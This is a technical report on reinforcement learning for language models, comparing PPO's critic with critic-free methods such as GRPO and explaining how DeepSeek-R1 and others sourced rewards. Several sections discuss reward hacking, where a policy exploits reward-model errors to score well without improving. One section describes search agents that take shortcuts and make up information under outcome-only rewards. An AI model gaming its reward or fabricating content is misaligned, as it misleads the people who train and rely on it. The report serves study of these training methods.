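### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Open-Reasoner-Zero also removes the reference model, leaving only the policy and the critic. By the earlier memory estimate, these take 224 GB if each has 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues (not the REINFORCE++ team) applied PPO to pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first.

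The training set had about 57,000 questions in mathematics and general reasoning. It excluded proofs and other problems that a simple rule could not mark reliably. The verifier looked for the final answer between two tags, which the models quickly learned to use without a separate reward. Performance levelled off early in a run on only the 7,500 MATH training problems, but kept improving with the larger dataset.

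Hu and colleagues set λ to 1 and used no KL penalty. They compared their largest model with two critic-free models trained from the same Qwen2.5-32B base. DeepSeek had trained one of them with GRPO. The other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with changes to the clipping and sampling. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Critic | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
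| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Yes | 48.1 | 36.0 | 92.2 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | No | 47.0 | – | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | No | 48.3 | 37.9 | 71.8 | 16.0 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 MATH problems, and GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions. DAPO's low scores on these two benchmarks are weak evidence about critics. Hu and colleagues noticed that the DAPO model tended to answer with an integer even when none of the options was an integer, probably because its training data had only integer answers.

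Open-Reasoner-Zero slightly outperformed DeepSeek's model with a tenth of the training steps. The critic may not be the reason for the faster progress, because a step can include any number of responses and the two runs used different data. Still, the result shows that PPO with a critic and a simple verifier can match GRPO on reasoning tasks.

### What a critic adds to an exact reward

A verifier that checks the final answer gives one reward for the whole response, even if a single token caused the mistake. Take the response to the primes prompt that counts 1 as a prime and ends in 78. The list is wrong, but the additions that follow may be flawless. With the made-up critic predictions from earlier and a group mean of 0.5, the advantages are:

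| Part of the response | Critic's prediction before this part | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0 | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of primes, including 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Additions | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Final answer | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Dr. GRPO penalises the correct additions as much as the faulty list. PPO penalises the list most, because failure was already likely when the additions began. Working out which tokens caused the result is called credit assignment.

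At λ = 1, the two methods still have the same average update, apart from Dr. GRPO's constant factor. Correct additions also appear in successful responses, where their advantage is positive, and over enough samples the positive and negative updates balance out. The critic reduces the number of samples this takes. It is useful even when the reward is exact, because the noise comes from sampling a limited number of responses.

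*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) suggests that critic-free training may handle some credit assignment by itself. In its experiments, the proportion of tokens that became more likely during training was about the same in correct and wrong responses, even though all tokens in a response had the same advantage. The paper proposes that an update to one token also affects identical tokens elsewhere, mainly where the policy has low confidence in them. Opposing updates would then cancel for tokens that correct and wrong responses share, while tokens found mostly in correct responses would become more likely.

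Hu and colleagues give another argument for a critic, based on responses that get stuck in a loop. In one example about a deck of cards, the policy repeated the same fraction until the response ended. The critic predicted lower rewards for such repetitive text than for coherent text. In most training iterations, PPO's advantages for tokens after the start of a loop were more negative than those GRPO would have assigned to the same responses.

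The low predictions don't explain this result, however. At λ = 1, the advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction, so a lower prediction raises the advantage. If a response fails, a prediction of 0.6 gives an advantage of −0.6, while a prediction of 0.1 gives only −0.1. The strongest penalty therefore falls on tokens before the prediction drops. The difference Hu and colleagues measured may come from the batch normalisation in their PPO setup, or from prompts on which every response fails, where GRPO's advantages are all 0. They also didn't train a model with GRPO for this comparison, so it doesn't show that the critic prevented loops.

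### VAPO and critics for long responses

Credit assignment matters most in long responses, where a critic is also hardest to train. DeepSeek points out that reasoning models often revise what they have written, so an early passage may be a poor guide to the final answer. The critic's task is still possible because it only has to predict the average outcome. But if the policy usually corrects a certain mistake later, the expected reward hardly falls when the mistake occurs, so even a perfect critic can't provide much information about it.

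Li and colleagues measured how well a critic could distinguish correct from wrong responses to the same problem using only their beginnings. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong response, the critic gives the correct one a higher prediction about 60% of the time after 1,024 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. From 4,096 tokens on, it does so 84% of the time.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *VAPO* that methods with a critic have a higher performance ceiling, because a critic can assign credit to individual tokens, reduce noise and generalise from one response to another. They used VAPO, their modified version of PPO, to train Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with a verifier. VAPO combines a critic with GRPO's practice of sampling groups, and the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 512 prompts per sampling round.

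Three of VAPO's seven changes to PPO concern the critic:

- **Pretraining.** The critic starts as a copy of a reward model and, as in Yuan and colleagues' repaired PPO, trains before the policy begins to learn, here for 50 steps.
- **Separate λ settings.** These also follow the repaired PPO, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's update.
- **A λ that depends on length.** VAPO introduced the length-dependent rule described earlier and sets α to 0.05, so the policy's λ is 0.998 for a response of 10,000 tokens.

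At this setting, the final reward has a weight of only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at the first token of a long response, so a good critic is essential.

VAPO reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 within 5,000 steps, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60–61%. Yue and colleagues then removed each change in turn:

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| DeepSeek's GRPO run | 47% |
| DAPO | 50% |
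| VAPO | 60% |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33% |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45% |
| VAPO without a higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53% |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| VAPO without several responses per prompt | 55% |

Pretraining the critic made the largest difference. When the critic was not pretrained, training collapsed much as it did with ordinary PPO, so a badly trained critic can be far worse than no critic.

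The critic accounts for only part of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO. VAPO also has an extra loss that trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, and its score falls to 54% without that loss. Most of the remaining changes that don't involve the critic come from DAPO or GRPO. The fairest comparison in the table is therefore probably between 54% with a critic and 50% without one, though DAPO also selects its training prompts differently.

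Yue and colleagues note that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which also used a critic, had only matched the critic-free methods. Hu and colleagues reply that VAPO reaches only about 60% of Open-Reasoner-Zero's score after the same number of iterations. VAPO's final AIME 2024 score is 12 points higher, so the two teams are partly comparing different things, namely final score and learning speed.

Long responses still cause problems for critics. *EasyPPO* (2026) describes PPO runs in which a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model could write up to 32,768 tokens per response. Excluding responses that reached this limit from the policy's update made training more stable, though not completely. When they were also excluded from the critic's training, almost every response eventually hit the limit, probably because the critic was no longer trained on any responses that failed for being too long.

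### Better critics in 2026

Qi and colleagues developed Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), a recipe that needs only one response per prompt. Besides the clipping rule and the length-dependent λ described earlier, it makes three main changes to common PPO practice.

The first keeps the critic's predictions within the possible range of rewards. If a verifier returns 0 or 1, the expected reward can't be below 0 or above 1, but an ordinary output layer can produce any number. BPCO converts the layer's raw output z into a valid prediction:

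$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right)$$

When rewards are either 0 or 1, a raw output of 0 becomes a prediction of 0.5, and even a very large raw output becomes a prediction below 1.

BPCO also trains the critic on the final reward alone, as VAPO does. Many implementations instead use targets that include the critic's own earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues found that such a critic can look almost perfect while training is unstable. They measured its accuracy by explained variance:

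$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\text{target} - \text{prediction})}{\text{Var}(\text{target})}$$

A value near 1 normally means that predictions are accurate, but here it mostly meant that the critic could reproduce its own predictions.

Finally, BPCO doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. When the policy gets nearly every problem right, advantages should shrink towards zero so that the policy stops changing. Dividing would scale them back up and turn small errors in the critic's predictions into large updates.

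Qi and colleagues tested the recipe on about 40,300 mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 24,000 tokens per response. BPCO beat Dr. GRPO in both training reward and accuracy on AIME 2025. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt but used fewer prompts, so both methods had the same total number of responses. Both also used the same clipping rule. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of the critic than the one between VAPO and DAPO. With two larger models, BPCO matched or beat the group-based method. It also improved training when the reward came from a grading rubric.

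Qi and colleagues also tried showing the critic the reference answer, which the policy doesn't see. In a small test, this made the policy learn faster, but its accuracy on new problems began to decline sooner.

The benefit of a critic seems to grow with the length of the task. Wei and colleagues varied the number of actions in a simulated pendulum task to find the batch size at which Dr. GRPO overtook PPO with heavy bootstrapping. With 5 actions per attempt, Dr. GRPO was already ahead at a batch size of 4. With 25 actions it needed a batch size of 256, and with 200 actions it needed 65,536. They argue that spreading one reward over more actions makes the gradient noisier. For language models acting in a computer terminal, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512. However, the critics in the terminal experiments could see the tests used for grading, so an ordinary critic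 might help less.

### Cheaper substitutes for a critic

Several recent methods try to provide some of a critic's benefits with fewer resources. Wei and colleagues mention SAPO, whose critic shares most of its network with the policy, and SPPO, which predicts one value for the whole response instead of one for every token.

*PVPO* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the baseline without training a critic. Before training, the reference model writes several responses to each prompt, and their mean reward becomes the baseline. PVPO updates this baseline every 500 steps. The baseline is valid, but it becomes less useful as the policy improves. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and the policy now solves it 80% of the time, a correct response still has an advantage of 0.8 and a wrong one only −0.2. PVPO also gives the policy correct solutions from a larger model for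 problems that the reference model never solves, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

PVPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as GRPO does. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces S-trace, a method that varies the weight of individual tokens without a critic. S-trace gives extra weight to the 20% of tokens where the policy was least certain what to write next, on the theory that these are often turning points in the reasoning. It raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.8 points over GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 6.2 points on a 4-billion-parameter one. Unlike a critic, S-trace doesn't estimate whether an uncertain choice made success more or less likely, so when a response fails, good choices receive the extra penalty along with bad ones.

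## Where the claim that GRPO needs no reward model comes from

The claim that GRPO needs no reward model probably goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it without a critic, which GRPO made unnecessary, and without a reward model, because simple rules could score the responses. DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model released alongside it, was also trained with GRPO, but DeepSeek used two reward models in the last part of its training.

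### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned its rewards

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and went straight to reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning. A short template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on both models, describes two kinds of reward:

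- **Accuracy.** For a maths problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, the program compiled the code and ran it on test cases.
- **Format.** Another check rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags.

These rules limited what the model could be trained on. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for example, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

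Someone still has to decide how much each rule counts. Zeng and colleagues report the values used in one reproduction of the method. A response scored 1 point for the correct format and −1 for an incorrect one. It also scored 2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for an answer that didn't fully match, and −2 for a missing or unreadable answer. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore scored 1 in total, while a wrong answer in the right format scored −0.5.

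R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training (the revised paper gives a final figure of 77.9%). DeepSeek describes the work as the first open research to show that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Many readers first encountered GRPO through R1-Zero, which was trained without a reward model.

### Separate reasons for removing each network

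DeepSeek dropped the critic mainly to reduce training costs. By the earlier estimate of 16 bytes per parameter, a critic as large as the policy would have needed about 10.7 terabytes of memory. The critic would also have been hard to train on such long responses.

DeepSeek also objected to how PPO applies the KL penalty. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response accumulates more of it. For example, if β is 0.02 and the logarithm in the penalty averages 0.01 per token, the penalties total 0.2 over 1,000 tokens and 2 over 10,000 tokens, which is twice the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. DeepSeek suspected that this could keep responses from getting longer. But the problem comes from where PPO puts the penalty, not from the critic. Open-Reasoner-Zero kept the critic and left out the penalty.

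DeepSeek avoided a reward model for different reasons. It had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy learns to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Retraining the reward model to fix those errors would take more computing power and complicate the process.

Both reasons are unrelated to the baseline. A policy can exploit a flawed reward model with or without a critic. Memory was also a much weaker reason to remove the reward model than to remove the critic. A frozen network of 671 billion parameters needs about 1.3 terabytes, an eighth of what a critic of that size would need, and DeepSeek's software moves each model out of GPU memory after its part of the step.

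Rule-based checks take up no GPU memory, but DeepSeek notes that they tend to run slowly, presumably because a program may have to execute a lot of code. DeepSeek's software therefore runs them while the GPUs are still generating and scoring other responses.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a response, early in the development of R1. It gave three reasons for abandoning them:

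- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A neural process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and then needs retraining.

This is a change from DeepSeekMath, where step scores helped a much smaller model. Both projects used GRPO, so the algorithm can't explain the change.

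In another failed attempt, DeepSeek used a value model to guide a search through possible solutions, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves. The value model was hard to train, and the language model could not keep improving through its own searches.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, also treats R1-Zero as a new step that builds on GRPO. In its reconstruction, the step was to apply GRPO to a pretrained model with rule-based rewards, avoiding a neural reward model for fear of reward hacking. DeepSeekMath, which removed only the critic, came about a year earlier.

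### Where DeepSeek-R1 used reward models

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed several languages. This is not surprising, since neither the accuracy rule nor the format rule rewarded readable prose. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning in two stages, with another round of fine-tuning in between. The algorithm was GRPO throughout, but the rewards changed:

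| Training run or stage | Critic | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | None | Rules for accuracy and format |
| R1, first stage | None | Rules for accuracy and language consistency |
| R1, second stage, first 1,300 steps | None | Rules |
| R1, second stage, last 400 steps | None | Rules for reasoning prompts, reward models for general prompts |

The language consistency reward is the proportion of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it directly to the accuracy reward. If 90 of 100 words are in the target language and the answer is correct, the total is 1.9.

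The fine-tuning between the two stages used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. Rules could not check all of the reasoning examples, so DeepSeek-V3 judged whether some responses were correct by comparing them with reference answers. DeepSeek calls this a "generative reward model", which is a judge model in this report's terminology. Here it only selected examples for fine-tuning and did not provide rewards for GRPO.

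A neural network can help build a verifier that itself contains no learned weights. For example, DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 programming problems whose original test cases were not public, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate new test cases. DeepSeek discarded the tests that correct solutions failed, then selected those that exposed faulty solutions.

The second reinforcement learning stage added prompts for tasks such as creative writing, editing and role-playing, where there is no answer for a program to check. DeepSeek trained two reward models for this purpose:

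- **Helpfulness.** This model learned from 66,000 preference pairs. It scored only the summary at the end of a response, so that the score would interfere less with the reasoning before it.
- **Safety.** This model learned from 106,000 labelled prompts. It scored the whole response, because harmful content can also appear in the reasoning.

The preferences probably came from a language model rather than people. The paper's appendix contains a grading prompt for a model to follow: write its own answer, compare two responses with it, and choose one of five verdicts, which range from the first response being "significantly better" to the second being so.

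R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 92.3% on Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness, compared with 70.0% and 85.5% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 Turbo judged both tests, but R1 also shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. R1 and V3 differ in so many ways that these comparisons can't show how much the reward models contributed.

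The effect of safety training is easier to see. R1 correctly answered 63.7% of questions in Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while V3 correctly answered 68.0%. DeepSeek says R1 refused some questions after safety training and could have scored above 70% without it.

### When the helpfulness reward rose and coding got worse

DeepSeek used the two reward models for less than a quarter of the second stage. A figure in the paper's appendix suggests why. Over about 700 steps of training with the helpfulness reward model, the reward trends upwards while the policy solves fewer problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website, at the first attempt. The decline is at most 8 percentage points, because the axis for this result runs only from 28% to 36%.

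DeepSeek presents the figure as an example of reward hacking. If the reward model has systematic biases, the policy can learn to write responses that score well but that people would not prefer, and its performance on complex reasoning may suffer.

The figure is good evidence that a rising helpfulness reward does not guarantee a better model. It is weaker evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense, because the policy might have become genuinely more helpful in conversation while losing some of its ability to program. To find out, DeepSeek would have needed people to compare responses from early and late in the run, much as OpenAI did in its earlier work on summaries.

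A rule that works as intended can have a similar side effect. When DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the reasoning in one language but slightly lowered the model's coding performance. This was not reward hacking, since the model did what the reward was meant to encourage. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find single-language responses easier to read.

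The helpfulness result still supports DeepSeek's decision to keep the reward models out of most of the training. The policy trained with rule-based rewards alone for the first 1,300 steps of the second stage. The reward models were then used for only 400 steps, which gave the policy less time to find their weaknesses.

### How the two removals became confused in print

Zeng and colleagues explain in their October 2026 survey that PPO's critic takes up extra memory, and that REINFORCE and RLOO avoid this. They then introduce GRPO as a method that "does not require an estimated reward model". Since the preceding passage is about critics, one would expect "critic" here rather than "reward model".

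Zeng and colleagues' own procedure for GRPO takes the parameters of a reward model as input. Their procedure for PPO doesn't list a reward model among its inputs, so someone who read only the procedures might conclude that only GRPO needs one. Later in the survey, they correctly explain that DeepSeek could drop the reward model for reasoning tasks because a verifier can check the solutions.

DeepSeek's wording may have contributed to the confusion. It calls R1-Zero's accuracy and format checks an "accuracy reward model" and a "format reward model" in the same passage where it rules out neural reward models for R1-Zero. If any scoring rule counts as a reward model, every GRPO run needs one, including R1-Zero's.

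A survey's organisation can also suggest a link between the algorithm and the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) discusses PPO under reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model, and GRPO under verifiable rewards. The GRPO section begins by noting that verifiable rewards can replace a learned reward model, then explains that GRPO eliminates the value model. Both statements are correct, but a reader could easily mistake the two changes for one. The abstract is clearer because it lists PPO and GRPO together as methods for verifiable rewards.

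Some authors treat R1-Zero's rewards as part of the algorithm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) refers to "GRPO's format reward", although GRPO's formulas don't mention the format of a response. In one of the guide's examples, a medical assistant proposes several recommendations for a patient, a component called the "Safety Critic" scores them, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages. The name is confusing because GRPO has no critic network. In this report's terminology, the Safety Critic is a source of reward.

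Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) clearly distinguishes the source of the reward, which defines what training aims for, from the optimizer, which determines how to estimate advantages and how far the policy may move in one update. But it credits GRPO to the R1 paper instead of DeepSeekMath, so readers who follow the citation to learn about GRPO will first find R1-Zero and its rule-based rewards.

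*What Broke & Why* correctly states that GRPO removes the critic, its optimizer state and its training loss. It then says that DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematics with verifiable rewards, but DeepSeekMath used a reward model.

### What the claim can mean

"GRPO needs no reward model" can mean at least three different things. It helps to ask whether each would also be true of PPO:

| Possible meaning | GRPO | PPO |
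|---|---|---|
| It cannot use a reward model | False | False |
| It can run without a reward model | True | True |
| Its well-known runs had no reward model | True of R1-Zero, false of DeepSeekMath and R1 | True of Open-Reasoner-Zero, false of InstructGPT |

GRPO accepts rewards from any source, including a reward model. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO as differing from PPO only in how it constructs the advantage. This is a good summary, except that it omits the different position of the KL penalty. Neither difference affects where the scores come from.

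GRPO can run without a reward model only if something else provides the rewards. Suppose a developer has been using PPO with a reward model to train a model to write poems about prime numbers. Switching to GRPO removes the critic. If the developer also deletes the reward model because "GRPO doesn't need one", there are no scores to average and training cannot continue. But for the prompt about the sum of the primes, the developer could have replaced the reward model with a verifier while still using PPO.

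The claim is therefore easiest to defend when it is about particular runs. Even then, it can be hard to say whether a run had a reward model. R1 used no reward model for most of its reinforcement learning, then used two at the end. A run that uses a judge model has no reward model in the narrow sense, but a neural network still produces its rewards.

### Rewards in recent critic-free training

Critic-free training is also used for tasks without exact answers. The chat experiments with REINFORCE++, GRPO and RLOO described earlier used a trained reward model. Several papers from 2026 use GRPO with judge models or rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response.

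*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) includes two such setups. In the simpler one, a fixed 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the prompt, the response and a reference answer, and scores the response from 1 to 10. This score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the reward. In the other, the same Qwen model writes a rubric for each question before training, using the question and its reference answer. During training, the judge sees the rubric instead of the reference answer, so a response can score well without resembling the reference text.

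Suppose the judge scores the four responses to the primes prompt as 9, 5, 3 and 9. GRPO's advantages are then 0.96, −0.58, −1.35 and 0.96. Rescaling the scores doesn't change these advantages, but it would change the ones RLOO or Dr. GRPO computes.

These runs have no critic, but they still have to run a second large network, the judge. By the earlier estimate of 2 bytes per parameter, the judge takes up 28 GB, twice as much as a 7-billion-parameter reward model. It also has to read and grade every response, four per prompt in these experiments.

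*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) comes close to directly testing what happens when the reward changes but the algorithm stays the same. The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks whose answers a program can't simply check. Some runs used a graded reward based on a rubric, while a control run used a binary reward. Every run had a group size of eight and the same learning rate, clipping limits and KL penalty.

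The other difference between the runs was resampling. With the graded reward, the researchers resampled groups in which every response had received the same score, since such groups give the policy no learning signal. They turned resampling off for the control run to show how often a two-valued reward produces such groups. That makes sense for demonstrating the problem, but a difference in the final results could come from the resampling as well as from the rubric.

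Rubrics can also help when the final answer is checkable but shows too little about how the model reached it. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains agents that search the web over many steps. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for the outcome, improved the agents at the training limit of 64,000 tokens of context. With 128,000 tokens, it sometimes left them worse at using the extra context than they were before reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts and made-up information, which an outcome reward doesn't penalise if the answer is right.

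C-GRPO adds rewards for meeting a rubric's criteria and supporting them with citations. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter agent by 5.1 points with the shorter context and 8.0 with the longer one. For a 30-billion-parameter agent, the gains were 2.6 and 6.0 points. On a sample of difficult search questions, the larger agent cited fewer web pages and met fewer criteria after training with ordinary GRPO than before, while C-GRPO increased both. C-GRPO differs from GRPO mainly in its reward, although its name suggests a new algorithm.

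## How learned and rule-based rewards behave under group averaging

GRPO can use either a reward model or a verifier without other changes to the algorithm, but normalisation has different effects on their scores. A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, contain small errors and almost never tie, whereas a verifier's scores have a fixed meaning and often tie.

### Constants that differ between prompts

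The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons can include an arbitrary constant c(x) for each prompt x. In GRPO, this constant raises every score in a group, and therefore also the group's mean, by the same amount:

$$\big(r_i + c(x)\big) - \text{mean}\big(r + c(x)\big) = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

The group's standard deviation doesn't change either. RLOO cancels the constant too, because the mean of the other responses also rises by c(x).

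Subtracting the mean of the whole batch removes only the average constant, so differences between prompts remain and inflate the batch's standard deviation. Suppose scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, while the average scores of different prompts have a standard deviation of 3. The batch's standard deviation is then √(1 + 9), or about 3.16. In plain REINFORCE++, beating the prompt's average by one point adds 0.32 to a response's advantage, while the prompt itself typically adds or subtracts about 0.95. About 90% of the variance in the advantages therefore comes from differences between prompts, not from which response was better. REINFORCE++ with baseline subtracts the group mean first, so the same response gets an advantage of 1.

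The leftover constants add noise without biasing the average update. It is unclear how much the noise matters in practice, since plain REINFORCE++ matched GRPO in Hu and colleagues' chat experiment, which used a reward model trained on comparisons.

A critic can also remove the constant, because it takes the prompt as input and can learn that responses to that prompt tend to score high. It needs training to do this, whereas a group mean works from the first batch.

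Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show what else the group mean cancels. A typical reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, and its last layer computes the score as w·h + b. After subtracting the group mean, the advantage of response j is:

$$A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar{h})$$

The term b cancels, as does any part of h that all the responses share. An error that raises every score for a prompt equally therefore has no effect on the update, though one that raises only some of the scores still does.

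This supports Shao and colleagues' remark that comparing responses within a group suits reward models. But the remark applies less well to their own reward model, which learned from Math-Shepherd's step labels instead of comparisons between responses. A model trained to predict such labels has a fixed zero point.

GRPO most closely resembles learning from comparisons when each group has two responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal scores into advantages of +1 and −1, which keeps only the sign of their difference. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that training then depends only on how often one response beats another. Nash learning from human feedback, which is based directly on preferences, tries to increase the same quantity.

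*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) goes further and argues that GRPO works with an imperfect reward model as long as the model ranks responses correctly. But a correct ranking isn't always enough in groups of more than two. Suppose three responses should score 3, 2 and 0. The second is above the mean of 1.67, so training should make it more likely. If the reward model gives 9, 2 and 0 instead, the ranking is still correct, but the mean rises to 3.67 and training makes the second response less likely. Ono and colleagues also mention that a large error on one response can shift the mean enough to reverse the advantages of others.

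### Tiny differences that count in full

Subtracting the mean keeps the distances between scores, but dividing by the group's standard deviation discards their scale. Here are two groups of four responses, each with a mean score of 1:

| Method | Scores 1.01, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 | Scores 3, 1, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| RLOO | +0.013, 0, 0, −0.013 | +2.67, 0, 0, −2.67 |
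| Dr. GRPO | +0.01, 0, 0, −0.01 | +2, 0, 0, −2 |
| REINFORCE++, both versions | +0.01, 0, 0, −0.01 | +2, 0, 0, −2 |

The last row assumes a batch of only these two groups, which has a standard deviation of about 1. A larger batch would change the size of the numbers but not the ratio between the two groups.

The difference between two scores implies a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response, but GRPO discards the scale of the scores. The best and worst responses differ by 0.02 in the first group and by 4 in the second. GRPO treats these differences alike, even though they imply probabilities of 50.5% and 98.2%.

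Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain why this is worse for learned rewards. They write a score as the response's true quality plus an error with variance τ². Errors then make up this share of the variance within a group:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\text{Var}(\text{true quality}) + \tau^2}$$

Suppose a learned reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality within a group of responses has a standard deviation of 1, errors account for about 1% of the variance in rewards. If the responses are nearly equal and true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, errors account for 80%. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so the advantages are equally large in both groups. Without that division, the second group's advantages would have only about 1% of the variance of the first group's,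 so its errors would have little effect on training.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate. For a given amount of noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt. Without noise, the bound is zero.

A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so sampling more responses doesn't average away its errors as it would random noise. If the model slightly overrates a certain phrase, it does so throughout the run, and GRPO can turn that small error into a full-sized update whenever the responses are otherwise similar.

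Li and colleagues tested the effect of the division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 10,000 chat prompts, eight responses to each, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model:

| Test | GRPO with the division | GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
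| NoveltyBench, distinct responses per prompt | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved all four results, although the uncertainty ranges on Arena-Hard overlap slightly. In the same comparison on mathematics problems, where a program assigned rewards of 1 or 0, the division made little difference. The paper argues that this is because these rewards contain no noise to amplify. The chat and mathematics experiments also used different models, so the type of reward may not be the only reason the results differ.

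The division also cancels deliberate changes to the scale of a prompt's rewards. If a developer triples all the rewards for a hard prompt to emphasise it, the standard deviation triples as well, so GRPO's advantages stay the same. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses multipliers that differ by prompt, and avoids this problem by applying them after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

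Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can hurt training when a run combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76.3% of the time. Without the division, this averaged 0% over five runs, while average accuracy barely changed, from 30.2% to 29.3%. The paper's GDPO method, which normalises the rewards separately, reached 80.7% on format and 32.8% on accuracy.

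### Ties and the difficulty of a prompt

A verifier that returns 1 or 0 often gives every response in a group the same reward. All the advantages are then 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens in a fraction $p^G + (1-p)^G$ of groups. For groups of eight:

| Success rate | Groups without a learning signal |
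|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% |

A run therefore wastes more of its samples as the policy learns to solve the training problems. DAPO addresses this by discarding groups whose responses all receive the same reward and sampling others in their place.

In mixed groups, the advantages depend on how many responses are correct. If k of the G responses are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$:

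| Correct responses out of eight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | Dr. GRPO: correct | Dr. GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, which is useful if the verifier is right, but a lone false positive gets the same +2.65.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) worry in *AGPO* that reinforcing common correct solutions makes the policy less varied, so it solves fewer problems when given many attempts. GRPO already reduces the advantage of a correct response from 2.65 to 0.38 as correct responses become common. The AGPO variant uses rewards of +1 and −1, limits the size of the normalised advantage, and subtracts 1 from the advantage of every wrong response.

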